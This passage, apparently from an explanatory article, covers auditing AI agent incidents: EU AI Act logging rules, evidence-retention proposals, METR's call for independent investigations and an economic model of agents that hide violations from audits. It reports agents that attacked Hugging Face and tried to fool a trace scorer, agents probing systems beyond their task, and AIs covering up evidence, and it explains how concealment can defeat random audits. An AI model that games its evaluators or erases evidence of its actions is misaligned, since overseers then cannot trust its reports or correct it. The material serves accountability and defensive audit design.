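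| Article | Who must act | What it requires | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, to help people identify risks and monitor its operation | Records |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a suitable period, normally at least six months | Records |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system and keep the logs under its control, again normally for at least six months | Records |
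| 86 | Deployer | On request, explain the system's role in certain decisions and the main elements of the decision | Reasons |

The three articles about records do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says that stand-alone systems in the listed fields now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into products subject to EU safety law have until 2 August 2028.

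It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027. The postponement that Cuatrecasas describes covers Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on that reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the article covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among the postponed sections.

None of these articles would normally cover the database job, since moving customer records is not a high-risk use. They could cover an agent that screens job applicants. Suppose such an agent looks for a driving licence in an applicant's CV, doesn't find one, and rejects the applicant before opening the attachment that contains it. Article 12 would require the system to be able to log events, but it doesn't specify that the log must include the full context or the written reasoning. The log would show that the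 agent hadn't opened the attachment only if the provider had designed it to record that.

The rejected applicant could ask for an explanation under Article 86 if the decision had legal or similarly significant effects and the applicant considered that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer might answer that the system ranked applicants and found no licence. That describes the system's role and a main element of the decision, but it leaves out the ordering mistake. Article 86 requires an explanation of the decision, but it doesn't require an account of what caused each step of the agent's run or set a test of whether the stated elements produced the output.

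The law comes closer to requiring an explanation of causes after a serious incident. The Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report such incidents. The third draft of the accompanying code of practice, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, would have committed companies to report the chain of events, as far as they could reconstruct it, and a root cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues observed in August 2025 that the EU had not yet explained how to carry out such an analysis or what information to base it on.

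California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to assess and report catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, including in quarterly summaries, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*. These reports could reveal that a company's agents have dangerous access, but they are no substitute for records of what one agent did in one run.

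### What to keep

Ezell and colleagues start from the possible causes of an incident and work back to the records that could test them. They sort causes into three groups:

- *System factors* come from how developers built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and scaffold.
- *Contextual factors* come from the task, the tools and the information the agent received.
- *Cognitive errors* are failures to notice information, understand it, choose well or carry out an action properly.

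For the database agent, a habit learned in training and a scaffold that drops instructions are both system factors. To test the scaffold explanation, an auditor needs logs of what the scaffold received and returned, and a history of changes to its code. The notice in the migration output is a contextual factor, so the auditor needs the full output and the tool's version. If the instruction to check was still in the context and the agent ignored it, that would be a cognitive error.

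Calling something a cognitive error can describe the behaviour without explaining it. For example, "the agent overlooked the instruction" doesn't explain why the agent overlooked it. Ezell and colleagues treat the category as a source of hypotheses and say it doesn't imply that agents think as people do. They consider written reasoning relevant to all three groups, but warn that it may not be faithful.

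Their proposal separates what a company should report from what it should keep in case investigators ask.

| | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and identifiers |
| System | Exact versions, and settings such as temperature and seed where these aren't sensitive | Training details, evaluation results and a log of changes to each version |
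| Tools | Name, version, what the tool can do and what access it needs | Each call and result, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use |

The state of the tools is easy to forget. In the database job, it includes the contents of the old table just before the deletion.

Keeping all records forever would be expensive and bad for privacy, so Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that companies extend when an incident needs investigation. Agents that handle money or use people's accounts could have longer default periods. As of August 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. An agent that deleted customer records too early would not normally violate those policies, so a developer who discovered the missing records after six weeks would have to rely on their own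 company's logs.

Some customers have agreements under which the AI company stores nothing. Ezell and colleagues accept that a thorough investigation may then be impossible, and suggest that AI companies restrict who can get such agreements. That would mean fewer incidents that nobody can investigate, but it would deny the strongest privacy protection to some customers with good reasons to want it. A customer could instead keep its own complete logs, as long as it starts before anything goes wrong.

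### Who may see the evidence

Public databases of AI incidents depend mostly on news reports and voluntary submissions, and Ezell and colleagues found that they lack activity logs, system details and information about tools. AI companies have this information for their own systems but have little incentive to publish embarrassing findings. Ezell and colleagues therefore want companies to let investigators of severe incidents work with the scaffold's code and the model version involved, on the company's premises if necessary.

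METR asked for more in July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. It wants AI companies to record incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, these researchers would need to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
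- read complete transcripts, or use the environments in which the incident happened;
- interview staff;
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count similar incidents during training.

For the deepest investigations, METR also suggests *ablation*, which means retraining the model without part of its training data to see whether its behaviour changes. Just as a replay can test the influence of the context, ablation could test whether the database agent's habit came from scripts in which a deletion follows a migration. However, retraining a large model would be far more expensive than rerunning an agent.

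METR also asks whether the agent would have been willing to do something worse in different circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the root cause. Investigators can't answer either question from the traces, so access to a working model matters as much as access to logs. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but the investigators in the Hugging Face case had six days.

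The terms of access also affect how much readers can conclude from an outside review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that their review was relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed no conclusions. Still, a reviewer who reads only a company's own report can test its arguments but can't check the records behind them. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future reviews because Anthropic has since announced a new policy on independent evaluators.

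Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. This fits OpenAI's finding that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their task during training. Apollo is trying to become such an evaluator, so it has a stake in the proposal. Evaluators who work inside a company for months may also find it harder to criticise that company.

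Companies can also audit themselves. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists logging, monitoring, access controls and incident response among the things internal auditors could check. Before an incident, these auditors could establish that logs contain what an investigator would need, which no outsider can arrange afterwards. Someone must also be able to act on an audit's result. Help Net Security reports an analysis of AI companies' published arrangements. The analysis found a named role able to approve temporary use of a model before an audit was finished, but no named role responsible for withdrawing the model.

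### When the agent expects an audit

Most of the evidence so far comes from agents that had no particular reason to hide anything from an auditor. In October 2026, the economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden published a working paper about an agent that has such a reason. Nordqvist (2026) describes their model in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*. A provider sets the agent's objective and decides when to inspect its actions. The agent either stays within its authorisation or violates it, in which case it can put effort into making the violation harder to detect.

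More inspection makes violations less attractive, so some agents stop breaking the rules. Those that continue have more to gain from hiding their violations. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how both can happen at once. An agent loses 20 points if an audit exposes its violation. Hiding the violation takes away 2 points but cuts the chance that an audit exposes it from 100% to 20%. Of 200 agents, 100 would gain 2 points from a violation and 100 would gain 5.

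| | 5% of runs audited | 20% of runs audited |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of an open violation | 0.05 × 20 = 1 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Expected cost of a hidden violation | 2 + 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 2.2 | 2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 20 = 2.8 |
| The 100 agents that would gain 2 | Violate openly | Comply |
| The 100 agents that would gain 5 | Violate openly | Violate and hide it |
| Violations | 200 | 100 |
| Violations found | 10 | 4 |

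Quadrupling the number of audits halves the number of violations, but the share of violations that the audits find also falls, from 5% to 4%. An auditor who saw discoveries fall from ten to four would therefore overestimate the improvement, and the remaining violations would be the ones that agents had hidden.

According to Nordqvist, infrequent random audits can still deter every type of agent in the model if three conditions hold. Some evidence must survive attempts at concealment, the agent must not know before it acts which runs the provider will audit, and the provider must be able to set large enough penalties. In the example, with 5% of runs audited, a penalty above 300 points would deter even the agents that gain 5 points. If hiding a violation removed all the evidence, no penalty would be large enough, because those agents could give up 2 points to hide it, gain 5 and face no risk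 of a penalty.

These predictions come from a theory. Gans and Holden did not measure how often real agents violate rules or hide what they did, and today's agents may not weigh gains and penalties this way. However, there is some evidence that agents change their behavior when they expect an inspection. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, expected a scorer to read their traces and tried to fool it.

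*Incentive-Responsive Agents* proposes software that combines random selection with a choice among different checks. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) gives each check k a cost and a strength sₖ, and picks the affordable set with the highest combined strength:

combined strength = 1 − Πₖ(1 − sₖ)

Suppose comparing the trace with the database's own log uses 1 unit of the audit budget and catches 60% of violations, while having a model read the trace uses 2 units and catches 50%. If the two checks miss violations independently, together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% for 3 units, the same share as a set of replays that uses 10. The software also randomises which claims it checks, because an agent trying to evade detection can prepare for a predictable audit.

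The formula assumes that the checks fail independently. If two models read the same falsified trace, both may miss the same violation, so the second adds almost nothing. A check on a separate record, such as the database's own log, is less likely to miss the same violations, so it adds more than its individual detection rate suggests.

Protecting records is therefore a security problem. METR's *Updates* page summarises an October 2026 article arguing that, as AIs begin to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, companies should treat the tools that record what their systems do as security-critical infrastructure. The page also reports that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new weaknesses. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute on 2 December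 2026, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to the institute's tests of models before release.

Gans and Holden also consider reducing what an agent gains from a violation. If an agent gets credit only for completing a task and the task is impossible, stopping honestly earns nothing. An unauthorised attempt may be worth the risk, especially if the worst penalty is losing credit the agent wouldn't have received anyway. Giving some credit for recognising that a task can't be done safely reduces the advantage of making the attempt. The Hugging Face case fits this pattern, since nearly all the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were ones no model had ever answered correctly.

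For the database job, a developer could apply most of this with little effort. The developer can have the database send its log to a server that the agent's account can't reach, and can wait until runs have finished before choosing which ones to audit. The developer can also tell the agent in its instructions that stopping to report a failed check counts as a good result and, if also training the agent, can reward it for doing so.
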